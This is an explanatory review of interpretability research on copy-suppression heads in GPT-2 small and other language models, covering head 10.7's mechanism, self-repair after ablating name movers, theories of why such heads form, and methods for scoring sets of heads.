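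The gap is larger on web text. The researchers recalculated 10.7's attention to each earlier token T using only the component of the current residual stream along T's unembedding vector, and left the head's output unrestricted. This version accounted for 25% of the head's effect, measured by KL divergence as before.

That figure differs from the 95.2% for the QK part of the earlier ablation because the two experiments measure different things. The earlier one used the logit lens to select likely tokens and then kept the head's real attention to them. It showed that the head's effect comes from tokens that the model predicts. In the stricter experiment, the head had to find those tokens using only the prediction's direction, and most of the effect was lost.

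The worst failures involved proper nouns and similar words. In these cases, the real head attended most to a capitalized word nine times as often as the restricted version did. The account is therefore weakest on the kind of word for which Wang and colleagues first noticed the head.

The researchers then made two adjustments. First, for each earlier token, they kept the part of the residual stream that lies along any of the token's related forms, so that a prediction of "prison" could draw attention to "prisons". Second, they learned two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, one to multiply the attention score and one to add to it. With both changes, the explained effect rose to 61%. They tested this on text they hadn't used to learn the numbers, but some of the improvement still comes from fitting about 100,000 values rather than from understanding the head better.

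Even then, the restricted version produced a KL divergence of at least 0.1 from the original model in 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of the 57, the real head had attended most to a capitalized word, a far higher share than the frequency of such words would suggest. McDougall and colleagues take this to mean that their method misses some cases of copy suppression, and that the head isn't performing a different task in them.

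The researchers have some further evidence for that reading. On the completions where 10.7 helps most, they measured how attention changed when they kept only the part of the query along the predicted token's unembedding vector, and then when they kept only the perpendicular part. The two changes were correlated across prompts. If the head sometimes attended to a token for a reason unrelated to prediction, the perpendicular part should have been enough by itself in many cases, but they found few. The name movers also write both parts at once. So the perpendicular part probably accompanies a prediction, but the researchers do not know what information it carries.

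In their post, McDougall and colleagues name this as the project's main limitation. They write that they long believed the unembedding vector was the main input to the query, because every experiment they had run was consistent with it. They found the problem only when they restricted the query to that vector. They suggest that sparse autoencoders, which became available after their work, might help identify the missing information.

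### A later test with true and false statements

Other researchers have since tested whether the negative heads suppress copying in general or only the copying of false statements. The question comes from experiments with prompts such as "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is". GPT-2 small usually repeats "Indonesian", though it answers correctly without the false statement. An earlier study found that 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer on these prompts, and that strengthening their attention to the false word makes the model give the true answer more often. This could mean that the two heads recognize false statements and suppress them.

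Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, first reproduced the effect. The unmodified model gave the true answer on 412 of 10,000 such prompts, compared with 5,274 when they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word by 10. When they instead modified randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to the same factor, the model still mostly repeated the false word.

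The researchers then replaced the false statement with a true one, so that the prompt stated the correct answer before asking for it. The more they strengthened the heads, the less often the model gave that answer. It did so in less than 90% of cases with attention multiplied by 5, and in less than 70% with attention multiplied by 10. The heads suppressed a true word when the model was about to copy it, as copy suppression predicts. If they suppressed only false statements, strengthening them should have made little difference here.

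Another comparison suggests that the heads don't help the model to recall facts either. In 62% of the original prompts, the subject of the sentence contained the true answer. With attention multiplied by 10, the model gave the true answer in 71% of those prompts. In the other prompts, it gave the true answer in only 23% and neither the true nor the false answer in 45%. Suppressing the copied word seems to let the model output whatever it otherwise would, which is only sometimes the fact.

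These experiments support the general account, but under artificial conditions. A factor of 10 is far outside the head's normal range, and at a factor of 100 the model almost never gave the true answer. The researchers also strengthened 10.7 and 11.10 together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Campregher and colleagues found that the effect of both heads varied with the kind of answer, such as a place, a language or an organization, and much less with the kind of subject. The three steps of copy suppression don't predict this pattern. The heads favoured the true answer in every category, but the effect was much larger in some categories than in others. The differences could come from how strongly the earlier layers predict each kind of word or from the heads' own weights, and the experiments didn't separate the two.

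## Do other models have such heads, and why does training produce them?

Several other models have heads that suppress copying, but most of the evidence comes from two families of fairly small models, GPT-2 and Pythia. Nobody yet knows why training produces such heads. Comparing models helps because they differ in design and training. If a model has these heads but lacks some feature of GPT-2 small, that feature can't be the only cause.

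### Two kinds of negative head in GPT-2 Medium

GPT-2 Medium is a larger version of GPT-2 small, with 24 layers of 16 heads each. McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test for head 10.7 on all 384 heads, measuring how strongly a prediction of a token draws each head's attention to that same token in the context. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three whose direct effect lowered the logit difference most on the IOI task.

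Two heads picked at random from the 384 would both be among those three about once in 25,000 tries. The true odds are less extreme, because heads with large direct effects tend to be in the late layers, where there are also more predictions to respond to. Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation. But the test covers only where the heads attend, and McDougall and colleagues say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in larger models.

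Another head in GPT-2 Medium lowers a name's logit in a way that helps with the task. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* found one active negative mover head in the model's IOI circuit, head 19.1. From END it attends to S2, the second mention of the subject's name, and lowers that name's logit. In the sentence about Mary and John, it would lower the logit of "John". This increases the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and path patching showed that 19.1 contributed more to it than any other head. It is presumably not one of the two heads that McDougall and colleagues found, since those reduce the logit difference.

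Heads 10.7 and 19.1 both lower the logit of the name they attend to, but they attend to different names, so 10.7 hurts the task score and 19.1 helps it. To find out what directs 19.1 to the subject, the researchers patched the inputs to its query. Heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9 had the most influence, and most of these do not steer the model's name movers. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in what 16.0 and 18.2 attend to, so it is still unclear whether 19.1 responds to a prediction of the subject's name, as copy suppression would require.

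The researchers also gave GPT-2 Medium a second task, in which it had to name the colour of one of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter. The model always named one of the three colours but chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. Head 19.1 had little effect. It put most of its attention on the first token of the prompt, which is often a sign that a head is inactive, and typically less than 5% on the colours. When the researchers forced it to divide its attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 78.1%. The head could have helped with this task too, because it lowered the scores of the tokens it attended to, but nothing in the model directed its attention to the wrong colours.

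In GPT-2 small, the name movers and negative heads both attend to the indirect object. The paper suggests that the two types of head may be able to attend to different names in GPT-2 Medium because that model is larger. Results from Pythia make size an unlikely explanation.

### Pythia and the anti-induction heads

McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI. Unlike GPT-2, EleutherAI's models were trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might lead a model to develop heads that react to one another's output. They also use separate matrices to embed and unembed tokens, whereas GPT-2 uses the same matrix for both. So neither dropout nor a shared matrix is necessary for copy suppression.

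Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that copy suppression heads in Pythia can help with the IOI task. Their paper, *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, traces the circuits of models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In their explanation, earlier layers have already predicted both names, and the heads lower the one that appears more often, which is the subject's. The pattern holds even in Pythia-160M, which has 144 heads, as many as GPT-2 small, so a model doesn't have to be large for its negative heads to lower the wrong name.

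If this explanation is right, the same mechanism can help or hurt the task score, depending on which names the earlier layers predict and how often each occurs. One could test this with the altered prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), which adds short remarks about Mary, such as "Mary sat on a bench", between the two clauses. With two such remarks, the correct name, Mary, occurs three times and the subject's name only twice, so heads that suppress the more frequent name should work against the correct answer.

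Tigges and colleagues can't rule out that Pythia also has heads like 10.7. When they analysed how the circuit works, they kept only heads whose ablation reduced the logit difference. Ablating 10.7 in GPT-2 small increases that difference, so they would have excluded an equivalent head in Pythia.

McDougall and colleagues also compared heads across several model architectures on two dissimilar tests. On the IOI task, they scored how strongly each head suppresses the name it attends to. On repeated sequences of random tokens, they scored how strongly each head lowers the logit of the token that continues the sequence. Olsson and colleagues had earlier noticed heads that do the latter in large models and called them anti-copying heads. McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads, because an induction head would raise that logit.

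Among heads that scored above zero on both tests, the two scores were strongly correlated. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small scored highest on both. The researchers conclude that the negative behaviour on IOI doesn't depend on the task. However, the correlation excludes heads that suppress on only one test, and it can't show that heads in other models respond to predictions the way 10.7 does.

### Few tests in recent models

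Few studies have directly tested for copy suppression in recent models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Some studies have found related behaviour on other tasks.

*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examined how Llama-3-8B-Instruct and other models answer questions with several correct answers, such as naming cities in a country. To list them, a model must promote the correct answers and suppress those it has already given. The paper measured how often each head raised or lowered the relevant tokens at each step. Averaged over the models and datasets, most heads did a moderate amount of both, whereas head 10.7 in GPT-2 small mainly suppresses. If larger models spread suppression over many heads that also do other things, researchers may not find a head like 10.7 in them.

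Gemma 3 12B provides a closer parallel. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) studied what happens when negating a question makes the original answer wrong. The researchers identified five heads that seemed to help suppress the original answer. They then ran the model on negated questions, but replaced these heads' outputs at the final position with their outputs on the original questions.

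This reversed 21.4% of the change in the model's preference between the two answers, compared with an average of 2.1% for random sets of heads from the same layers. Restoring only the part of head 31.13's output that came from attending to the answer's tokens raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129 and lowered that of the alternative by 0.028. In the smaller Gemma 3 4B, five separately chosen heads reversed 29.5% of the change, compared with 12.0% for random ones.

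Head 31.13 therefore appears to lower an answer when it attends to that answer's tokens, much as 10.7 lowers a word it attends to. In copy suppression, though, a head lowers a token because earlier layers have predicted it. These experiments vary the negation, and neither study isolates the effect of earlier layers' predictions. Researchers could isolate it by repeating, on one of these models, the tests of 10.7's weights and the ablation that preserves only copy suppression.

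Some recent work on the negative heads still uses GPT-2 small. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) breaks the model's weight matrices into small components and uses them to explain the IOI circuit. In head 11.10, the components that matter most for writing relate to names and female pronouns. The paper also traces the head's attention to "Mary" to an S-inhibition signal from head 8.6.

That seems to conflict with McDougall and colleagues' finding that 11.10 loses almost all of its preference for "Mary" when only its input from the name movers changes. The two findings might be compatible if 8.6 affects 11.10 mainly by influencing the name movers, whose output 11.10 then responds to. Otherwise, researchers still disagree about what 11.10 responds to, even in the model they have studied most.

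### Three explanations

McDougall and colleagues set out to explain what head 10.7 does and leave the question of why it forms to later work. They offer three theories, which they call speculative, and more than one could be true. The heads may form to reduce overconfidence, to correct naive copying by earlier layers, or to offset a side effect of using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding.

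The overconfidence theory develops the guess by Wang and colleagues that the negative heads hedge. Suppose earlier layers predict that a word from the context will come next, and such predictions are right 90% of the time. When the copied word is wrong, assume all the remaining probability is on the actual next word. The table gives the loss in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms.

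| | Copied word gets 0.99 | Copied word gets 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when the copy is right (90% of cases) | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Loss when the copy is wrong (10% of cases) | 4.61 | 2.30 |
| Average loss | 0.47 | 0.33 |

Raising the copied word's probability from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.1 nats when the copy is right and raises it by 2.3 nats when the copy is wrong. These effects cancel on average if the copy is right about 96% of the time. If it is right only 90% of the time, a head that brings the probability back down to 0.90, by subtracting 2.4 from the copied word's logit, lowers the average loss by about 0.14 nats.

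The same subtraction does harm if the earlier layers are already well calibrated. If the copied word starts at a probability of 0.90, subtracting 2.4 from its logit lowers the probability to 0.45 and raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.78. A head that lowers every copied word by a fixed amount could make predictions worse overall. To avoid this, the head has to respond to how strongly the earlier layers predict the word, and head 10.7 does attend more to a word when they predict it more strongly.

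The calculation shows why lowering an overconfident prediction is useful. It doesn't explain why a separate head would do this, when training could instead make the copying heads write less.

The naive copying theory may explain why training produces these heads. Most words are more likely to appear in a text if they have appeared there already. Once an article mentions Adobe, for example, "Adobe" is more likely to appear again. Early heads might learn this rule crudely and raise the probability of earlier words even where they don't fit. Later heads would then correct this, as 10.7 does when it suppresses a second "love" after "All's fair in love and".

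A head that only reduced overconfidence would lower the probability of the model's top prediction without changing what that prediction is. In this example, removing 10.7 changes the top prediction from "war" to "love", so here the head does more than reduce overconfidence. But a single well-chosen prompt can't show whether changing the prediction or reducing overconfidence matters more during training.

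The theory about embeddings starts from the fact that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. If the model unembedded the current token's embedding directly, the dot product of the token's vector with itself would tend to be large, so the model would predict the same token again, such as another "the" after "the". In the notation used for 10.7's weights, the matrix W_U·W_E has large entries on its diagonal. Negative heads could form to cancel this effect by attending to the current token and lowering its logit.

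Pythia is the main evidence against the embedding theory as a general explanation, since it has copy suppression without a shared matrix. McDougall and colleagues found their strongest negative heads in GPT-2 small and in GPT-2 models that Stanford researchers trained independently, all of which share the matrix. Sharing the matrix might therefore strengthen the heads without being necessary for them. However, Pythia also differs from these models in other ways, including its training data.

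All three theories also predict that 10.7 would fail to suppress function words such as "of" and "the", so this exception can't help researchers choose between them. In GPT-2 small, these words tend to have shorter unembedding vectors than the average token. This might make predictions of them less confident, leaving less overconfidence to correct. It would also make their entries on the diagonal of W_U·W_E small, leaving little for a head to cancel. According to the naive copying theory, early heads wouldn't learn to copy "of", because seeing it once doesn't make another "of" more likely.

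### What the heads do to the model's confidence

Of the three theories, overconfidence is the one with direct measurements from the trained model. McDougall and colleagues first looked at entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability:

H(P) = −Σₜ P(t) · log P(t)

Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the model spreads probability over more tokens. In the two-word example above, lowering the copied word's probability from 0.99 to 0.90 raises the entropy from 0.06 to 0.33 nats.

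To find a head's direct contribution, the researchers calculated the entropy of the model's final predictions, then recalculated it after subtracting the head's output. Most heads lower the entropy, as one would expect of components that help a model settle on a prediction. Head 10.7 raises it the most, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also raise it noticeably.

Head 8.10 is a surprising member of this group, because in the IOI circuit it is one of the S-inhibition heads. McDougall and colleagues classify it as a negative head on the basis of its effect on ordinary text. Its direct effect makes the prediction worse on most tokens, although it lowers the loss on average. It must therefore help by a larger amount in the minority of cases where it does help. That is the pattern one would expect from hedging. (Head 9.5 has the same pattern.)

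Higher entropy isn't always an improvement, since a model can also be too unsure. McDougall and colleagues therefore measured calibration, which compares a model's confidence with how often it is right. When a perfectly calibrated model gives predictions a probability of 70%, 70% of them come true. The researchers plotted this relationship for GPT-2 small, subtracted the line for perfect calibration, and measured how closely the result resembles the curve for a model that is always completely certain. The score is 0 for perfect calibration and 1 for complete overconfidence. By this measure, most heads make the model more overconfident. Head 10.7 reduces overconfidence the most, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also reduce it.

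The paper adds that removing 10.7's direct effect switches the model from net overconfidence to net underconfidence. This contradicts the accompanying measurement, because removing a head that makes the model less confident should make the model more confident. The paper may have reversed the direction, in which case the model is overconfident without 10.7 and slightly underconfident with it. The entropy result also indicates that the head lowers confidence. On either reading, the head's effect is about as large as the model's total calibration error.

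McDougall and colleagues point out that the calibration effect could be incidental, and they don't conclude from these measurements that the heads form in order to calibrate the model. A head that lowers the leading prediction for any reason will usually make the model less confident. A head that formed to correct naive copying would therefore produce similar results.

They also distinguish between why a head forms and how it reduces the loss in the finished model. Training continues long after a head first appears, and the head can acquire new functions during that time. For example, head 10.7 suppresses related forms of a word as well as the word itself, but measurements of the finished model can't show whether it began to do so only after forming for another reason.

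### A model in which suppression raises confidence

Copy suppression does not always lower confidence, and a much simpler model provides a counterexample. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and no MLPs to read an unsorted list of ten numbers and then output them in ascending order. A head can do this by attending from the current number to the next larger one in the list and copying it.

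Whether a suppressing head formed depended on the training data. With numbers drawn uniformly from 0 to 50, neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists were about 4.7 apart on average, and the two heads divided the range between them. When the training data favoured lists with smaller gaps, averaging about 2.2, the heads first divided the range the same way, but one head's share gradually shrank. That head then switched to suppressing the numbers it attended to, while the other copied the whole range.

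Among datasets with similar average gaps, the heads' roles depended on how much the gaps varied. With very little variation, one head did nearly all the sorting and the other almost switched off. With more variation, the second head became a suppressor, and with more still, the two heads divided the range. Urdshals and Urdshals think that a second copying head helped too little on the simpler data for training to maintain it. Weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, weakened the second head until it could not handle any part of the range alone. It could still make a small correction to the first head's output.

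To see what the correction did, the researchers replaced the suppressing head's output with its average. The model sorted as accurately as before, but its loss and the entropy of its predictions rose slightly, so the head had been making the model more confident. The researchers suggest that suppressing heads adjust the output of copying heads to fit the data, lowering confidence where copying is often wrong, as in GPT-2, and raising it where copying is nearly always right.

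This is copy suppression in a looser sense than in GPT-2 small. The two heads are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output or respond to a prediction as 10.7 does. The argument that later heads correct earlier heads' mistakes doesn't apply either. The experiment does show that a negative head can form without overconfidence to correct, and that a modest change in the training data can determine whether one forms.

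### What training checkpoints can show

Each theory implies something different about the period in which a negative head first forms. McDougall and colleagues propose tests that use saved checkpoints.

| Theory | What checkpoints should show |
|---|---|
| Overconfidence | As the head forms, it helps most where earlier layers give a wrong word an extremely high probability |
| Naive copying | The head forms as other heads begin to copy |
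| Shared embedding matrix | Early in training, the head mostly attends from each token to itself |

Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerge in Pythia models of different sizes after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Copy suppression heads emerge over about the same period, but vary more in how quickly and strongly they do so. This fits the naive copying theory.

Dahiya and Blondin found that Pythia models go through a phase early in training in which they prefer the wrong name on IOI prompts. Pythia-160M's accuracy was lowest after 2,000 training steps, or about 4 billion tokens, when it chose the correct name only 32% of the time. The model got worse at this task during this phase even though its loss on ordinary text kept falling.

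The researchers identified a set of heads that contribute to the error. Replacing these heads' outputs with their averages over sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference at the low point by 0.80. To check that the heads copy a name, the researchers changed only what these heads read at the first mention of the subject, putting the other name there. The heads then favoured that name.

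Head 8.9 lowers the wrong name the most in the fully trained model, so they then traced it back through the checkpoints.

| Pythia-160M, head 8.9 | Attention from END to S2 | Direct effect on the subject's name |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.22 |

Copying was therefore already causing errors when the suppressing head had almost no effect. The researchers also put the head's final weights into the model at step 2,000 and left everything else unchanged. This raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, about a third of the way to its final value. In the 410M and 1B models, the corresponding heads closed 68% and 41% of the gap. So a suppressing head would have been useful before training produced one.

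They found a similar order in two of the Stanford GPT-2 models. At step 1,500, the heads that would later suppress the wrong name had almost no effect on the logit difference. By the end of training, replacing them reduced the logit difference by 1.9 in one model and 1.5 in the other.

Copying comes first, as the naive copying theory predicts, but the overconfidence theory also requires this order, since a model can't be overconfident about a copy before it has learned to copy. The probabilities at the low point are more informative. On average, Pythia-160M gave the wrong name a probability of only 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%, so it favoured the wrong name but was far from certain of it. If head 8.9 formed to reduce extreme confidence, that confidence must have occurred on other text. Dahiya and Blondin measured these probabilities only on IOI prompts, so their results don't rule this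 out.

They don't claim to know why copying develops first. Suppression may become useful only once the model has something to suppress, or the order may come from the training data. To tell which, researchers would have to change the data or interfere with copying during training and see whether suppression still develops. The checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, and most of head 8.9's shift in attention took place between two of them.

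*Detection Without Suppression*, a 2026 ICML paper, describes the same early phase across 15 training runs. A simple classifier could tell from Pythia-160M's activations at S2 whether a name was repeated with 99% accuracy, when the model chose the correct name only 41% of the time. The classifier already reached about 89% on an untrained model, so the 99% overstates what the model had learned. The activations contained information about the repetition, but the S-inhibition heads that would later use it did not yet have large effects. These results concern heads that help with the task, so they bear on head 10.7 only indirectly.

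The proposed tests require following a head like 10.7 on ordinary text while it forms, and none of these experiments does that. The Stanford GPT-2 models would suit these tests well because they have strong negative heads, a shared embedding matrix and saved checkpoints. At step 1,500, the heads that later became suppressors in these models had almost no effect on IOI prompts, but they might already have been attending from each token to itself and lowering its logit, as the embedding theory predicts. An experiment that measures only the difference between two names' logits would miss this.

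## What do the negative heads do when the name movers are removed?

When the name movers are removed, the negative heads subtract less from the correct name. Wang and colleagues found this when they ablated all three name movers at once to check for similar heads they had missed. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.4, even though these three heads had the largest positive direct effects in the model.

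With the name movers removed, a second round of path patching showed that heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors. The negative heads worked against the correct name less strongly, and head 10.7 now had a positive effect. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

Some of the new contributors were S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues took the eight heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, and called them backup name movers, though they describe the choice as arbitrary. These eight behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 resemble ordinary name movers, 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, and 11.2 favours the subject's name. Head 9.7 attends to S2, but one passage of the paper describes it as copying that name and another as writing negatively.

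Wang and colleagues suggested that the model learned to compensate because OpenAI trained it with dropout. But Pythia models were trained without dropout and still have copy suppression, so dropout can't be necessary for the negative heads' part in the compensation.

### How copy suppression offsets part of the damage

A negative head can contribute to self-repair by suppressing less when a name mover is removed. Suppose a name mover adds 3 to the logit difference and a later negative head responds to that prediction by subtracting 1, which leaves a logit difference of 2. If researchers ablate the name mover, the negative head has nothing to suppress and the logit difference is 0. It has fallen by 2 rather than 3 because the negative head no longer subtracts 1.

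In GPT-2 small, negative head 10.7 loses most of its preference for "Mary" without the prediction from name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so it no longer lowers Mary's logit much more than John's. The third name mover, 10.0, can't influence 10.7 because they are in the same layer, but all three name movers can influence the other negative head, 11.10.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the self-repair comes from each head. Let x be a head's direct contribution to the logit difference before the ablation and y its contribution afterwards. For a head c,

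share of self-repair = (y_c − x_c) / Σᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ)

where the sum covers all the components downstream of the name movers. To see how this works, add a backup head to the invented example. It contributes nothing at first and 1.5 once the name mover is gone, so the output falls from 2 to 1.5. The suppressor's contribution has risen by 1 and the backup's by 1.5, which gives them 40% and 60% of the self-repair.

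On the IOI task, the two negative heads together accounted for 39% of the compensation for removing the name movers, not 39% of the logit difference that the ablation removed. McDougall and colleagues attribute almost all of this 39% to copy suppression, since the name movers control where both heads attend. The other 61% is a net figure, because any head whose contribution fell reduces the total.

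The paper is inconsistent about which heads the researchers ablated. The text refers to all three name movers, but a figure caption mentions only those in layer 9. If the caption is correct, head 10.0 was still active and could itself have compensated.

Copy suppression doesn't obviously explain why 10.7's contribution turned positive in the 2022 experiment. Without its target to suppress, the head should contribute about zero. For a positive contribution, it would have to raise Mary's logit relative to John's, for instance by lowering John's more. Without the name movers' input, 10.7 still attended slightly more to "Mary", which would suggest a small negative contribution instead. However, McDougall and colleagues changed only that input, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

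### How backup heads differ from negative heads

Negative and backup heads both raise the logit difference when the name movers disappear, but their attention changes in opposite directions.

| | While the name movers predict "Mary" | After researchers ablate them | Effect on Mary's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend more to "Mary" | Attend less to "Mary" | Lower it |
| Backup heads | Attend less to "Mary" | Attend more to "Mary" | Raise it |

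McDougall and colleagues checked this pattern in the model's weights, using 141 single-token names. For each name mover and each later head, they calculated how copying one name would affect the later head's attention to each of the 141. If the name mover copied "Mary", negative heads would tend to attend more to "Mary" than to other names, and backup heads would tend to attend less to "Mary" than to the others.

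Two experiments suggest that backup heads are not triggered by the loss of the prediction itself. In the first, the researchers removed the part along Mary's unembedding vector from the outputs of the name movers and 10.7, and passed the edited outputs only to the queries of later heads. This deleted the direct prediction of "Mary" but left everything else those heads wrote. If the missing prediction triggered the backup heads, their contribution to the logit difference should have increased, but for most of them it hardly changed.

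The second was the experiment described earlier, in which strengthening 9.9's prediction of "Mary" made the negative heads attend more to that name. The same change did not produce the expected decrease in the backup heads, so they must respond to something else that the name movers write. The researchers could not identify it.

Initial checks on other models gave similar but not identical results. In one of the Stanford GPT-2 models, ablating earlier name movers made one head write less against the correct name. Unlike 10.7, this head attended equally to IO and S2 in the intact model.

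### Why 11.10 partly covers for 10.7

The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Head 11.10 reads the residual stream after 10.7 has written to it, and it suppresses a word less when 10.7 has already lowered that word's score. If researchers ablate 10.7, the prediction stays strong and 11.10 suppresses it more.

McDougall and colleagues tested this on ordinary text by ablating 10.7's effects on later components while keeping its direct effect on the output. This raised the average loss by about 0.002. When they restored the connection from 10.7 to 11.10, the loss rose only about half as much.

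The researchers think the first ablation causes too much suppression. Head 10.7 still lowers the word's score directly, but 11.10 no longer receives that correction and suppresses the word again, more strongly. However, restoring the connection made little difference to the KL divergence, which surprised the researchers and doesn't fit neatly with this explanation.

An ordinary ablation of 10.7 would understate its effect because 11.10 would partly compensate. Ablating only 10.7's direct effect on the model's output avoids this, since 11.10 still receives 10.7's normal output.

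### Later studies of self-repair

Other researchers have found self-repair in larger models. *The Hydra Effect* described compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, and late MLPs that erase the leading prediction (recounted in Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*). In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed part of self-repair to layer norm, which rescales what remains after an ablation. They attributed another part to a few MLP neurons that counteract an earlier head's output and do so less when the head is removed, much as the negative heads do. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

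*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the backup heads in GPT-2 small. In its setup, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When the researchers held those heads at their normal outputs, so that they couldn't respond, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. The change in the backup heads therefore caused part of the repair.

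Their method for finding backup heads measures how much a head's importance grows:

score = effect of ablating the head after removing the name movers − effect of ablating it in the intact model

They measured each effect by how much it changed the logits of the whole vocabulary, giving more weight to likely tokens. Given a random pair of one backup head and one other head, the method ranked the backup higher 94% of the time. The best method that examined only the intact model reached 67%. They also removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, and the figure fell to 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The backup heads therefore respond to the loss of these particular name movers, not to damage in general.

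Layer norm can't explain most of this response. When Gong and colleagues held its scaling fixed, the backup heads retained about 80% of their growth in importance. But their method looks for heads whose effects grow, so it probably misses the contribution of negative heads, which add to self-repair when their effects shrink.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether compensating components switch on at all. They argue that these components are already working against an earlier signal in the intact model, and that an ablation merely releases this opposition. To test this, they varied the strength of the signal, λ, instead of just deleting it. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. They propose that a later component's contribution follows a straight line:

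contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal, and γ is how it responds to the signal. They call a component with a negative γ a counterweight. In the invented example, the suppressor could contribute −λ and the backup 1.5 − 1.5λ. Both would be counterweights, even though as λ falls from 1 to 0, the suppressor rises from −1 to 0 and the backup from 0 to 1.5.

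Most of the evidence comes from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judging whether statements were true or false. Of 81 neurons and other small units, 68 had a response that differed reliably from zero, and most of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at intermediate strengths fairly well. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights.

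This account fits copy suppression well, since 10.7 attends more to a word when earlier heads predict it more strongly. The account would also allow 10.7 to turn positive if its own contribution were above zero, but that only restates the observation. Gong and colleagues' results offer some support, because their backup heads were already contributing 0.57 before the ablation. However, ten heads and one other task are limited evidence for a single explanation of self-repair.

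### Why ablating one head at a time is misleading

Self-repair distorts estimates of how important each component is. In the invented example, with the backup included, ablations would give the following results.

| Ablated | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | |
| Name mover | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Suppressor | 3 | +1 |
| Backup | 2 | 0 |
| Name mover and backup | 0 | −2 |

The name mover supplies the whole answer, but removing it lowers performance by only 0.5. The backup appears irrelevant until the name mover is gone. Removing both lowers performance by 2, so adding up their separate effects underestimates their combined effect. Gong and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2 small, where ablating the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

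*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a component's patching score combines its own effect with interaction terms, which measure how much that effect depends on the state of other components. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, these terms can make a component look unimportant or look more important than it is.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, propose a remedy based on a standard puzzle about causation. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it anyway, so her throw seems to make no difference. Its effect shows up if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hits the bottle.

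In a language model, the equivalent is to ablate a component while holding some later ones at their normal outputs so that they can't compensate. Ordinary scoring gave the name movers as a group 0.14 and the backup heads 0.74. Averaging over different choices of later components to hold fixed changed the scores to 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backup heads.

### Searching for sets of heads

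Testing every possible set of heads would take far too long, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues developed JuntaLearner to learn which sets are worth testing. It gives each head a score that determines how likely the head is to be included in a set. At each step it draws several sets, replaces their heads' outputs with those from altered prompts, and measures how far the logit difference falls. It then adjusts the scores to favour heads in the sets that caused larger falls. The sets shrink during training, from 20 heads to one in the default version for GPT-2 small, and the method finally ranks all the heads.

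The researchers judge a ranking partly by whether the model needs the heads at the top. They call this measure "kill":

kill = (normal score − score with the circuit patched) / (normal score − score with all heads patched)

A kill value of 1 means that patching the circuit does as much damage as patching every head. Adding 10.7 to a circuit could raise or lower kill. Patching 10.7 alone raises the logit difference, which lowers kill. In a circuit that already includes the name movers, patching 10.7 might raise kill slightly if its contribution has turned positive, as it did in the 2022 experiment.

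A circuit could also score well on kill because it contains heads that the model needs for everything. The researchers therefore apply the same patch to the model's other tasks, such as addition and subject-verb agreement:

net = kill on the chosen task − average kill on the other tasks

They cap the first term at 1 and count any improvement on another task as zero, so that gains on one task can't hide damage to another. If patching a circuit gave a kill of 0.9 on IOI and an average of 0.3 on the other tasks, its net score would be 0.6.

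The experiments covered five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers averaged each measure over circuits of different sizes, giving extra weight to small ones.

| Method | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, settings chosen for each task | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Patching one head at a time, ranked by signed effect | 0.64 | 0.47 |
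| Patching one head at a time, ranked by size of effect | 0.56 | 0.40 |

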